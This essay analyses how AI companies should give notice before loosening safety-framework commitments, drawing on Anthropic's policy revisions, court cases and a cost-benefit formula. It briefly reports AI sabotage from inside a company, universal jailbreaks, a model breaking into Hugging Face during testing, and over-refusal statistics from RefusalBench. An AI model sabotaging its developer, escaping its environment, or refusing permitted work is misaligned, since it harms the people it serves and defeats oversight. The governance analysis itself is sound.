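Any of the five steps could determine which version of the framework applies to a model. The start of training is hard to fake because a large run uses a lot of computing power for weeks. But the company may not know for months whether the model will cross a threshold, and the start date is unclear if the company builds the model by training an older one further. Outsiders can easily date a public launch, although staff may have been using the model long before then. The decision on whether a model crosses a threshold is closest to what the framework regulates, but the company chooses when to make it.

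A company can also reschedule each of these steps separately. Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining until January, paused general releases and delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model, according to The Straits Times. Anthropic said it delayed pretraining to improve its safeguards, and there is no sign that it was working around a rule change. But a company that wanted to work around one could delay the same three steps.

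### Three rules for pending models

The simplest option is a decision-date rule, under which the company applies whichever version of the rule is in force on the day it makes each decision, whatever stage the model had reached when the company proposed the change.

A pending-model rule is stricter because the old text continues to apply to every model already in training or evaluation when the company published the loosening.

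A crossed-threshold rule covers fewer models. The old text continues to apply only to models that have reached the relevant threshold by the end of the notice period, or that the company cannot show to be below it. If the company weakens a safeguard without changing the threshold, the relevant threshold is the one that triggers that safeguard.

In the earlier example of the dangerous laboratory task, a company proposes on 1 March to raise its threshold from 10 percentage points to 20, and the change takes effect on 30 April. The company has been training a model since 1 February, and on 10 April it finds in tests that the model adds 14 points.

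| Step | Date | Decision-date rule | Pending-model rule | Crossed-threshold rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold decision | 20 April | Model has crossed (old text) | Model has crossed (old text) | Model has crossed (old text) |
| Internal deployment | 25 April | Stronger safeguards | Stronger safeguards | Stronger safeguards |
| Public launch | 15 May | No stronger safeguards (new text) | Stronger safeguards (old text) | Stronger safeguards (old text) |

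Under the decision-date rule, the company would have to protect the model for the five days when only its own staff use it, but could then remove the safeguards before offering it to everyone else. It could avoid even those five days of required protection by moving the threshold decision and internal deployment to 30 April.

The other two rules give different results if training takes longer. Suppose the company tests the unfinished model on 25 April and finds that it adds 4 points, then finishes training in June and finds that it adds 14. The pending-model rule would require the stronger safeguards because the model was in training on 1 March, but the crossed-threshold rule would not, because on 30 April the company could show that the model added fewer than 10 points.

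That gives the company a good incentive to publish early, though it may look like a loophole. A loosening can benefit a model in training if the company publishes it early in the run, before anyone knows how the model will perform, but not if the company publishes it after seeing the test results. Under the pending-model rule, early publication wouldn't help any model already in training, so the company would have less reason to publish early.

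An advantage of the pending-model rule is that it requires only a list of models and dates, not a judgement about the models' capabilities. But it would also apply old requirements to models that were not the reason for the loosening. When Anthropic lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, for example, a pending-model rule would have kept older models on the three-month schedule while newer ones were tested every six months. A company that releases a model every five or six weeks would soon be following several versions of its framework at once.

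The pending-model rule may also miss models already on the market, which the public cares about more. If the old text covers only models in training or evaluation on the day of the proposal, the company can remove the safeguards from an existing product when the notice period ends. The crossed-threshold rule covers launched models too.

Its main difficulty is deciding what the company must show, and version 2.2 set a demanding standard. Anthropic had to identify the most likely and most serious ways someone could misuse the model, and run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. It had to try to get the best performance from a version without safety training, using the resources a realistic attacker would have, and forecast how much further training might improve the results. If it could not provide this evidence, it would treat the model as having crossed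 the threshold.

This puts the burden of proof on the company. It can't escape the old rule by postponing a test until the notice period ends, because without the test it can't show that the model is below the threshold. The outside reviewer who classifies changes could also check the company's evidence, since the company would have a strong interest in finding that its own model is below the threshold.

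The old text should not bind these models forever. Otherwise, a company might have to run expensive safeguards on an ageing model for years while a stronger one, launched under the new text, did without them. One reasonable limit is a second period of 60 days, so that the old text no longer applies to any model 120 days after the company publishes the loosening. In the example, it would bind the 14-point model until 29 June. A company would then gain little by rewriting a threshold for a single launch, since Amodei considers even a six-week delay substantial. However, holding back a finished model also has drawbacks.

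### Version 2.2 and Claude Opus 4

Anthropic published version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 14 May 2025, eight days before it launched Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections. The ASL-3 security standard is meant to stop most attackers from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The standard already listed internal employees among those attackers, and version 2.2 kept that phrase but changed a footnote to it.

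In a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), Anthropic promised controls that would "mitigate most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In version 2.2, it narrowed this to "basic insider risk" and excluded "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders". It counted employees as sophisticated insiders if they had standing access to the systems that handle the model weights or could ask for temporary access, and as basic insiders otherwise.

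Whether an employee counts as "sophisticated" therefore depends on their access, not their skill. A junior engineer who can request an hour on such a system qualifies, but a skilled hacker in the finance department does not. The definitions also overlap, since an engineer who can request access but hasn't yet seems to fit both.

Under the old wording, Anthropic had to guard against most employees who might copy the weights to sell them. The new wording removed this requirement for employees with access to the relevant systems, who are best placed to do it.

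Anthropic gave a reason for each of the two thresholds that required ASL-3 security. For weapons, it was most worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets past the safeguards, than through theft. It also thought few employees could steal a model. For automated AI research, it was mainly worried that an AI system would sabotage the company from inside, which does not require stealing the weights.

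The argument about weapons is plausible if it only compares how likely the harms are, but it leaves out how long they last. A company can fix a jailbreak but can't recall weights that a thief has posted online, and a single thief is enough to give large numbers of people access. The argument about research fits poorly with the rest of the policy, which still required the ASL-3 security standard at that threshold. It is odd to require a standard against theft because of a danger that mostly doesn't involve theft, and then cite that danger as a reason to weaken the standard.

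Soon after the launch, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that Anthropic had quietly lowered its requirements just as it had to meet them. He also doubted that the change was minor, because outsiders didn't know how many employees had access to systems that process weights. If most technical staff did, the company had given up a large part of the protection. The standard still required protection against criminal groups, but these groups often break into companies by taking over an employee's account, so a company that is vulnerable to its own staff may also be vulnerable to them.

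With a 60-day notice period, the old footnote would have applied until 13 July 2025, so Opus 4 would have launched under it. That would have made no difference if Anthropic already met the old standard, but outsiders don't know whether it did. If Anthropic didn't meet the standard, the policy allowed interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network used for nothing else. If those were impossible, Anthropic had promised to delete the weights.

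The duty to secure a model continues after launch, so the choice of rule would have mattered then too. Under the decision-date rule, the new footnote would have applied to Opus 4 from 13 July. The pending-model rule would have kept the old footnote in force, since Opus 4 was already close to launch on 14 May. The crossed-threshold rule would have done the same, since Anthropic had applied ASL-3 as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the weapons threshold. With the 120-day limit, the old footnote would have stopped applying on 11 September.

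### Learning late that a requirement is too strict

Another commenter replied to Greenblatt that a company may have good reasons to lower a requirement at the last minute. People learn a great deal about the risks as a model approaches a threshold, and an unbiased company might conclude that it had set the requirement too high. A late change would be hard to defend if people understood the risks well in advance. Under a voluntary policy, each company is supposed to act on its own judgement, so late changes should sometimes happen even when everyone is honest.

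The commenter accepted that biased judgement would produce the same pattern and that outsiders would struggle to tell the difference, but saw this as a reason to want something stronger than voluntary policies. In the commenter's view, these policies are useful mainly for showing how companies are thinking at a given moment, and people have overestimated how much they guarantee.

Greenblatt answered that much of the value of a published policy comes from letting people comment on it in advance and press for improvements, and that a late change gives them no time to do so. He accepted that weakening a policy as it came into use might sometimes be justified, but thought people should disapprove by default, especially if the company hadn't explained the change well. He doubted Anthropic's argument about automated research and noted that the company had not explained the timing at all.

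The commenter was largely persuaded and suggested that companies say in their policies how they will make changes, perhaps with a public comment period first. Even a short period might help.

The commenter is right that a late change is weak evidence of bad faith. But new information is not a very convincing explanation for this change. Anthropic had published the old footnote in version 2.1 only 44 days earlier, and its reasons for replacing it did not depend on anything it had learned about Opus 4. In March, jailbreaks were already a more likely route to misuse than theft. Anthropic may have learned while putting the controls in place that the old standard was impractical or very expensive, but its changelog doesn't mention this.

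Greenblatt's argument holds even if the change was justified. A reader who agreed with Anthropic about insiders could still have asked how many employees the new definition covered, and the company could have answered before the launch. A notice period also doesn't require anyone to settle whether the company was biased. The drawback is that an honest company that concludes late that a requirement is wrong still has to follow it for the model that provided the evidence.

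### Anthropic's research threshold in November 2026

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is a harder case, because the company can cross it without any single model doing so. Zinner explains two ways to meet it. One is to have a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is the doubling in the pace of progress, which the company only has to "observe or expect".

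On 9 November Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.2 and wrote in its system card that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Mowshowitz (2026) disputed this finding in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and accused the company of gaslighting its readers. The next day, Anthropic disclosed in its amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this judgement on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

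Zinner quotes both documents and argues that they are compatible, because the card assesses one model while the prospectus assesses the company's research as a whole. He found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) confirms that the company amended its filing on 10 November, but the article is about the share sale and does not mention the threshold.

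Anthropic was also considering updating the policy to preserve human control over the development of frontier models, according to its 2 November amendment, as reported by TechCrunch and relayed in UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. That sounds like a tightening, which could take effect at once. But a revision could also raise the threshold that Anthropic had just met.

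Suppose Anthropic had proposed on 1 December to replace the doubling with a tripling. With a 60-day notice period, the higher threshold would take effect on 30 January 2027. Under the decision-date rule, the company could reassess itself that day and find that it no longer met the threshold. It could then drop the plans tied to the threshold, including recording critical AI development work and using AI to search the records for security threats and concerning behaviour.

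The pending-model rule would cover the frontier model whose full internal deployment Anthropic had pushed back. It would not cover the company's next model, because that model's pretraining would not have started by 1 December. Yet Anthropic based its determination partly on what it expected from future models, which the rule would leave out.

The crossed-threshold rule also works badly if the company applies it one model at a time. Anthropic's uncertainty about Mythos 5.2 suggests that it could not show the model was below the threshold. The old text would therefore still apply to that model, but probably not to the next one. When a threshold depends on the company's rate of progress, the rule should bind the whole company. Anthropic would have met the old threshold before the change, so its plans would stay in place for all its models until 31 March 2027, 120 days after the proposal.

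Version 3.4 raises a similar problem. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models it had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but even with private data could not rule out that the company had already crossed the threshold. Under the crossed-threshold rule, the wording that Anthropic replaced on 8 July would have applied until 5 November, so the company would have had to follow stricter requirements for several months because of models that both it and METR considered low-risk.

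Readers would also have lacked much of the evidence they needed to judge a proposal in November. Anthropic redacted some of its forecasts from METR's wider assessment. In the post that ETV Bharat reproduced, co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report "in the coming weeks" on where the company stood relative to its policy. A company in this position should publish such a report before the notice period for a higher threshold begins.

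### Pending matters in law

Legislators and courts often have to decide which rule applies to something that began under an old law and ended under a new one. In *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), Barbara Landgraf sued her former employer over sexual harassment at work. While her appeal was pending, Congress passed a law that let victims claim damages they could not claim before. The Supreme Court refused to apply it to her case. Unless Congress clearly provides otherwise, courts presume that a new statute does not increase liability for past conduct or add new duties to completed transactions.

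That presumption protects people from new burdens, and loosening a commitment puts no new burden on an AI company. *Landgraf* therefore does little to support keeping the old text for pending models. The Court also held that a law isn't retroactive merely because it upsets expectations based on the old one. It identified the conduct that a law regulates and asked when that conduct happened. That approach favours the decision-date rule, because launching a model in May counts as conduct in May even if the company trained the model in February.

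Another federal statute, 1 U.S.C. 109, fits the crossed-threshold rule better. Under it, repealing a law does not cancel penalties or liabilities already incurred under that law unless Congress expressly cancels them. Before Congress adopted this principle in the nineteenth century, repealing a criminal law could end prosecutions already under way. By analogy, a company incurs a duty to protect a model once the model crosses a threshold, and raising the threshold later should not cancel that duty. The analogy is imperfect because Congress can cancel the liabilities, while a notice rule would have to deny the company that power for a time.

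In 2008 Avenal Power applied to build a gas-fired power plant in California. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had one year to decide on the permit but took about three, and in the meantime it adopted a stricter air-quality standard for nitrogen dioxide. Because its delay had been unfair to the company, the EPA issued the permit under the old standard. In *Sierra Club v. EPA* (2014), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck the permit down, holding that the Clean Air Act required the plant to meet the standards in force on the day the agency issued the permit.

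The case seems to support a decision-date rule, which gave the plant's neighbours more protection because the new standard was stricter. If the EPA had relaxed the standard while the application was pending, the same rule would have given them less. A notice rule meant to protect outsiders can treat the two situations differently. It should apply a tightening to pending models at once, but after a loosening it should keep the old text in place for models that have crossed the threshold.

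The EU's AI Act has a more detailed transition. Under Article 111, developers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Most high-risk AI systems already on the market when their own rules begin to apply are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. These provisions, which give companies time to adapt to new duties, show that a transition rule can apply to individual models, set a final date and specify what happens if the company modifies the product.

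Anthropic recently wrote a transition rule for its security disclosures. When it finds a security flaw in someone else's software, it reports the flaw privately and publishes it after a deadline. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, Anthropic will cut the deadline for serious flaws from 90 days to 30 for reports it sends from 1 January 2027. Reports already open will keep their old deadlines. The software's maintainers will therefore have until 31 March to fix a serious flaw reported on 31 December, but only until 31 January to fix one reported a day later.

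Such a cutoff is arbitrary but easy to understand, and it protects maintainers who have planned their work around the old deadline. As with the pending-model rule, a matter's start date determines which text applies. The rule causes little trouble here because every open report reaches its deadline within 90 days, whereas a model may remain in use for years.

Anthropic also had serious reports that were past the old deadline but still unpublished. It gave the maintainers concerned 30 more days, according to Help Net Security. Anthropic therefore set separate terms for new, open and overdue reports in a single policy change, and it could do the same for models when it changes its safety framework.

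### Launches timed for the end of the notice period

Under a decision-date rule, a company can publish a loosening on 1 March and launch a model that depends on it on 30 April. This may be acceptable, since readers have had 60 days' notice. It is worse if the company launches the model with strong safeguards on 25 April, while reviewers and journalists are paying attention, and removes them on 30 April. The crossed-threshold rule prevents that removal, because the model stays under the old text after the notice period ends.

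With a 120-day limit, the company could still plan to remove the safeguards on 29 June, but it would first have to run them for two months or hold back the model for that long. It should also have to announce the removal when it happens, since customers may have chosen the model partly for its protections and may not remember a notice from March.

A company could also publish a loosening the day before it starts a training run. The pending-model rule would not cover the new model, because training would start a day too late. The crossed-threshold rule would probably not cover it either, because after 60 days the company could well show that the partly trained model was below the threshold. This matters less than a last-minute change, because readers would have the rest of the training run to object. But the notice should list planned training runs alongside pending models, so readers can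 see which model the company has in mind.

### Renamed and split models

If the old text binds a model by name, a company can avoid it by releasing the same model under another name. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while approved organisations can apply to use Mythos. Anthropic does this openly and for a sensible reason, but it shows that a product name doesn't reliably identify the underlying model. The old text should apply to the weights, whatever the company calls the products it builds on them.

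The old rule should also cover later versions built from a covered model's weights, for as long as it covers the original. Otherwise, a company might train the model a little further or compress it, then claim that the result is new. The EU brings an old system under new, stricter rules once the developer changes its design significantly. That test would not suit a loosening, because a company could escape the old rule by making the model more capable.

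Distillation, in which a new model learns from an old one's answers, is a harder problem. The new model has different weights but may have many of the same abilities. If it has crossed the old threshold by the end of the notice period, the crossed-threshold rule covers it anyway. If the company trains it afterwards, the new text should apply, since otherwise the old text might bind nearly every future model through some earlier model it learned from.

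Companies could also divide a capability among several models. Suppose one model adds 7 points to beginners' success at the laboratory task, and a second adds 6 by checking the first one's instructions. Each effect is below the old threshold of 10, but together the models might add 13. If the company offers them as one product, it should test them together.

### Internal use

A rule that applies only to public releases would miss some of the most important uses of a model. A company can use an unreleased model to write code, run experiments and help train its successor, and may have less reason to release a model that is especially good at this work. By 30 November 2026 Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, so a notice rule tied to public launches would not have applied to any new model it used only internally during the pause.

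The AI Act generally excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model or system reaches the market. If a notice rule also applied only from that point, a company could use a model internally under the looser rule during the notice period and would have to follow the old rule only if it launched the model.

Anthropic's own documents offer better starting points. Version 2.2 treated employees as users whom the deployment safeguards had to cover. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report also describes a separate review process for models before internal deployment. The date of that review could be the first point at which the old text applies to a model's use.

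The company would still have to define internal deployment. Staff often get access in stages, and a company could describe months of work by a few hundred engineers as testing. The old text should apply from the first time anyone uses the model for work other than evaluating it, even if only one team has access. Automated use should count too, because a model that runs experiments on its own may have no human user.

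Some requirements have to apply even earlier. A thief can steal the weights of a model that nobody is using yet, and the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face did so during testing. If a loosening weakens security or the monitoring of training runs, the old rule should apply to a model once it crosses the threshold, even if it is still being trained.

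## What is lost when a justified loosening has to wait

A notice period delays good changes as well as bad ones. If a rule's burden outweighs the risk it removes, each day of notice prolongs that burden. The burden of waiting varies widely between rules, and it would have been close to nothing for some of the rules Anthropic relaxed in October 2024.

### Rules that Anthropic found too strict

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy allowed six months between full rounds of testing instead of three, because the shorter interval had rushed the company's teams. One round finished three days late, and the teams used the extra time to improve the tests, according to Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*. Anthropic also disclosed that some tests had lacked basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as having it reason step by step. The company didn't blame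 the schedule for those gaps, but hurried teams are likely to leave gaps like these.

The LessWrong post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* called the new six-month interval weaker but fine for now. It said the interval would probably become less acceptable as models came closer to being dangerous, and favored testing each finished model before release at that point, even though such tests delay launches and tempt companies to rush. It also objected that Anthropic promised only to check "routinely" whether six months had passed, so the company could check after five and a half months and again after seven and a half, overrunning the limit without breaking the rule.

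A commenter on the post noted that the old rule seemed to require each round to finish within three months of the last, which is awkward when nobody knows how long a round will take. Counting from the start of each round might have prevented the late finish without doubling the interval.

With 60 days' notice, the three-month limit would have applied until 14 December 2024. Two deadlines three months apart can't both fall within 60 days, so the wait would have meant at most one more round of hurried tests for Anthropic.

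Version 2.0 also turned the threshold for autonomous replication (a model copying itself and surviving unaided) into a checkpoint. Under version 1.0, a model crossed the threshold if it passed half of a set of simpler precursor tasks, each taking a human expert two to eight hours. Anthropic said that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and that it no longer thought these abilities required ASL-3.

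A commenter on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a LessWrong copy of the announcement, found this unsettling because Anthropic had not explained why the abilities no longer counted and had replaced them with a trigger the commenter considered much riskier, the ability to automate AI research. The commenter withdrew two other objections after a reply, but not this one. The complaint is fair because the changelog gives Anthropic's conclusion without the analysis behind it.

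A commenter on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quoted a critic from SaferAI, who objected that the 50% score had been a measurable threshold and the new thresholds were not measurable. The old threshold was less firm than this objection implies, because version 1.0 of the RSP described its tasks as placeholders that would almost certainly change.

Anthropic would probably have lost nothing by waiting in this case, because its tests had put its models well below the threshold. In the worst case, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have passed half the tasks, and Anthropic would have had to hold it back from 22 October to 14 December 2024 (53 days), because it did not activate ASL-3 safeguards until May 2025. Under a crossed-threshold rule with a 120-day limit, the delay would have lasted until 12 February 2025.

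Anthropic could not reliably meet a third requirement. Version 1.0 called for a safety buffer, so that tests would give warning well before a model reached a dangerous level, even if the next model used six times the effective compute. Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer, and that its techniques could not predict the buffer with confidence. Sixty more days under the old rule would have prolonged a breach that the company had already disclosed, without producing a better technique. The delay would have been embarrassing but done little other harm.

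### What users, staff and the company lose

Delay does more harm when a rule affects a product that people use. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a deliberately broad filter that sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. On 6 August, Anthropic replaced the filter on its own platforms with one that sent about 85% fewer biology questions to the weaker model in the company's tests.

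For those 58 days, doctors with clinical questions and people who wanted help with lab results, symptoms or biology homework often got answers from a weaker model. Professional biologists gained less from the new filter because it still blocked most work in virology, toxicology and drug design.

Anthropic's safety framework requires filters at least as robust as the company's first ones but doesn't list the questions they must block, so Anthropic could make this change without loosening the framework. If the framework had required the broad filter, and Anthropic had given 60 days' notice on 7 August, that filter would have stayed in place until 6 October. The company could have avoided much of that delay by publishing the new boundary when it began retraining the filter, since the notice period and the engineering work can run at the same time.

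It is harder to say whether the change was warranted. Anthropic checked that the new filter still generally caught harmful and dual-use questions (those that could serve either medicine or weapons). But it gave the 85% without a figure for dangerous questions that got through, so readers can't weigh what users gained against any loss to the public. A notice with both figures would have let biologists judge whether the change was worth making.

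Better evidence of needless refusals comes from *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), which put 141 protein-design questions to 19 models from several companies. Each group of three questions set the same task for different targets, from a harmless human protein to one from a dangerous pathogen. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across the models. Some of those refusals were right, so these are not error rates.

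The result for Claude Opus 4.7 is stronger evidence that a loosening is warranted, because the model refused more questions without catching more of the dangerous ones. Its score for distinguishing dangerous questions from harmless ones was 65% lower than that of earlier versions. Weidener and colleagues add that a single refusal can also stop every later step in a researcher's automated pipeline. They work for a company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, and used three AI models to classify the answers, so their results should be checked independently.

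AI researchers had a different complaint about Fable 5, which at first limited its help with building frontier language models and did not tell users. Anthropic apologised in a statement to Fortune (2026) and made the limits visible, but warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the filters. Telling users about a limit does not loosen it, so a notice rule would not have delayed that correction.

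The company itself loses revenue while a product waits, though much of it arrives later, when the product launches. Customers who sign with a competitor in the meantime may never come back, and a company with a launch every few weeks can lose some customers this way each time.

Safety staff may also spend the notice period on work that everyone involved considers unimportant. The testing teams in 2024 are one example, and Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic, has given another. The ASL-3 security standard led the company to focus on a few controls against theft of model weights, such as limits on how much data can leave its systems. He thought those controls were a reasonable bet, but worried that they had drawn effort away from many small, dull improvements that protect against a wider range of attacks. The critic in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* later reached a similar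 view in the comments, concluding that tying a company to specific safeguards would waste resources.

A sixty-day wait is a modest loss if staff know that the rule is about to change, because they can do the minimum the old rule requires and start on the new priorities. The loss is larger if the old rule requires them to build something expensive that the company will abandon on day 61.

In its case for version 3.0, Anthropic stressed the loss of ground to less careful developers. But its argument was mainly about pauses with no end date, and a notice period does end. A developer a few months ahead would still be ahead after waiting 60 days, while one level with its competitors might fall behind for a while. The damage would be greater if competitors' models improved so quickly that two months decided who led the industry, or if the company had to wait several times a year. It would be smaller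 if competitors had the same notice rule.

### How slow revision affects what companies promise

A notice rule may do harm even before it delays a loosening, because a company that expects to be unable to correct a mistaken commitment quickly may write vaguer commitments, weaker ones or none at all.

Karnofsky thought that the firm commitments in Anthropic's earlier policy had worked well for the filters against chemical and biological weapons. Building the filters took cooperation from many teams with other priorities, and the policy made it clear to all of them that the company's leaders wanted it done. The goal was ambitious but achievable.

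The commitments for more capable models were different. Staff understood them to require protection against state-backed hackers, perhaps within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do this in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. The goal was too far out of reach to motivate anyone. Teams could gamble on long shots, or make gradual improvements and hope that the deadline came late.

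Karnofsky also thought the commitments put pressure on the company's risk assessments. If Anthropic found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to pause alone, at great cost and, in his view, with little benefit to the public. Staff therefore had a strong reason to find that the model had not crossed it. Karnofsky had felt this pressure himself, though he did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions.

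He concluded that a firm commitment makes it harder to do the wrong thing later if its author's forecast is right, but harder to do the right thing if the forecast is wrong. He preferred public goals that a company can miss if it accepts the embarrassment, together with detailed reports on risk.

Anthropic also considered defining the higher safeguards so that it could easily meet them, but rejected this because it would have undermined the policy's purpose. A less scrupulous company, or one facing a long notice period, might choose this option.

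In his reply to Karnofsky, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that Anthropic should not keep a promise to pause if pausing made no sense, and he credited the company for admitting the change before it had broken the promise in practice. But he thought it should still face consequences. People had relied on the old commitments when deciding whether to work for Anthropic or support it. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Williams and Freund also describe the old policy as a commitment to pause.

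Karnofsky had cited the angry reaction to revisions as a reason to make fewer firm commitments. Mowshowitz answered that this anger is what enforces the commitments. A voluntary commitment restrains a company only if breaking it hurts the company, so a company that removes commitments because people get angry when it breaks them has removed the restraint. He thought public goals were useful but did little to restrain a company that had changed its mind. He also used one of Karnofsky's arguments against him, saying that if governments find it easier to require what companies have already promised, companies that promise less leave governments with less to require.

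Karnofsky and Mowshowitz both have a point, and they disagree more about commitments than about notice. Karnofsky wanted some friction in revising the policy, though less than version 3.0 had met. He had begun pushing for that change in February 2025, a year before it took effect. A fixed 60-day notice period adds predictable friction without requiring anyone to treat every loosening as dishonourable. It would also have given Mowshowitz the chance to argue while the old promise still applied.

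Karnofsky considered the change urgent because he thought the old requirements were distorting safety work every day. But a notice period need not have delayed it. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee quoted by Mowshowitz, said drafts close to the final version had been widely visible inside the company for at least three months. If Anthropic had published the text on 26 December 2025, it could still have taken effect on 24 February 2026, the actual date. The Board would have had to approve it two months sooner, and the company would have had to defend it in public while the old policy was still in force.

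The effect on how companies draft their commitments is harder to predict. Anthropic made its policy less specific in version 2.0, when it faced no notice period, so companies have other reasons to be vague. They also gain from being specific, because clear promises attract staff and reassure governments. A notice rule gives them another reason to be vague, since reinterpreting a vague clause is easier than amending it. Treating each new reading as a change and resolving doubts against the company removes some of that advantage, but doesn't help if the company never makes the promise.

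The day before it adopts a notice rule, a company could also loosen every commitment it might later regret. The rule can't prevent this because it isn't in force yet, but the public can compare the framework before and after adoption.

### A formula for the length of the wait

In *Timing Rules and Legal Institutions* (2007), the legal scholars Jacob Gersen and Eric Posner argue that the timing of a law can matter as much as its content, because it affects when the benefits and costs arrive and who receives them. They defend timing rules as a way to limit self-interested lawmaking and bad decisions made in haste or panic. A developer that rewrites a threshold shortly before a launch may have both problems. But a delay that holds up such a change also postpones the benefits of a sound one.

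A simple model puts the two effects together. Let *w* be the chance that a proposed loosening is warranted, *C* the cost of delaying a warranted one by a day, and *H* the harm from an unwarranted one that takes effect. Suppose that *N* days of scrutiny stop an unwarranted loosening with probability

q(N) = Q(1 − e^(−N/τ)).

*Q* is the chance that scrutiny would stop it if the notice period lasted forever. The time constant *τ* measures how quickly scrutiny works: after *τ* days, it has reached about 63% of its full effect. The best notice period maximises the expected harm avoided minus the expected cost of delay:

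(1 − w)q(N)H − wCN.

One more day of notice adds (1 − w)QH·e^(−N/τ)/τ in avoided harm and costs wC. The first amount shrinks as the days pass, while the second stays the same. The best length is where they are equal:

N* = τ ln[(1 − w)QH/(wCτ)],

or zero if the logarithm is negative, because then even the first day costs more than it saves.

Suppose that 70% of loosenings are justified, scrutiny can stop at most 30% of the unjustified ones, *τ* is 20 days and each day of delay costs $10 million. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for an AI company.

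| Harm from an unwarranted loosening (H) | Best notice period (N*) | Net benefit at N* | Net benefit of 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0 days | $0 | −$334 million |
| $5 billion | 23 days | $147 million | $8 million |
| $20 billion | 51 days | $1,302 million | $1,290 million |

If the harm is $20 billion, choosing 60 days instead of 51 loses less than 1% of the benefit. If the harm is $5 billion, 60 days loses almost all of the benefit, and if it is $1 billion, the company would do much better with no notice period. With these inputs, 60 days is the best length only when the harm is about $31 billion.

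The best period also depends on how often loosenings are warranted. If 90% are warranted instead of 70%, the best period for a harm of $20 billion falls from 51 days to 24. If only half are warranted, it rises to 68. People who trust a company's judgement will therefore favour a very different period from people who don't, even if they agree about everything else.

A company that plans ahead can lose little by waiting, because it can publish its notice earlier than the fixed day the model assumes. If good planning cut the average cost of a day's delay from $10 million to $2 million, the best period for a harm of $5 billion would rise from 23 days to 56. This is the main reason 60 days can be sensible even when the harm is moderate. The company can also publish during a holiday or a rival's launch, when fewer people are paying attention, which would reduce *Q*.

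Nobody can measure *H* for the worst outcomes, and the average depends heavily on them. Suppose that an unwarranted loosening usually does $5 billion of harm but has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The average harm is then about $15 billion, and the best notice period rises from 23 days to 45. A reader who puts the chance at 0.1% would get about 27 days. The formula shows how much the notice period depends on the chance of catastrophe, but it provides no way to estimate that chance.

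Putting a price on a catastrophe also ignores that it may be irreversible. A company can compensate customers for a delay, but it can't recall stolen weights or undo a pandemic. This favours a longer wait than the formula gives, especially if people expect to learn more about the risk meanwhile.

Another weak point is the shape of *q(N)*, which assumes that scrutiny does most good in the first few days. In practice, people have to find the notice, read it and consult colleagues before they can object. If this preparation takes *d* days and scrutiny then works as before, the best period for a harm of $5 billion becomes 23 + *d* days, and each day of preparation costs $7 million on average. If *d* is more than about 21 days, this cost outweighs the benefit of any notice period. A period that ends before anyone has prepared an objection is also worse than no notice, because it delays the change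 and stops nothing.

Finally, the model leaves out how scrutiny affects warranted loosenings. Readers may improve them, as they did with Anthropic's research threshold, or public pressure may wrongly block them. The model also treats *w* as fixed, although a company may propose fewer doubtful loosenings if it knows people will have time to read them.

### Drug approvals in the United States

Researchers have compared the harm from delaying new medicines with the gain in safety. In 1992 Congress let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge drug companies fees, which it used to hire more reviewers. In return, the agency agreed to targets for faster decisions. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimated that earlier access to drugs saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that drugs later withdrawn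 for safety reasons cost at most about 56,000 years of life.

By that estimate, the old delays harmed patients at least three times as much as the faster reviews did. People notice the victims of a dangerous drug more easily than the patients who died waiting for a good one, and a framework that counts only the harm from loosening would similarly leave out the harm from delay.

The comparison has limits. The FDA became faster partly by hiring reviewers, so the result doesn't show that the same staff could safely have done less work. The drugs had also already been through clinical trials, and the agency can withdraw one that turns out to be dangerous. An AI company may loosen a threshold with much less evidence, and the possible harm isn't limited to the people who use the product.

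Deadlines can also cause mistakes. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found that drugs the FDA approved shortly before its deadlines later had more safety problems than drugs it approved at other times. FDA staff disputed some of the data. The finding resembles Anthropic's complaint that the fixed date for its three-month tests led people to put finishing on time ahead of doing the work well.

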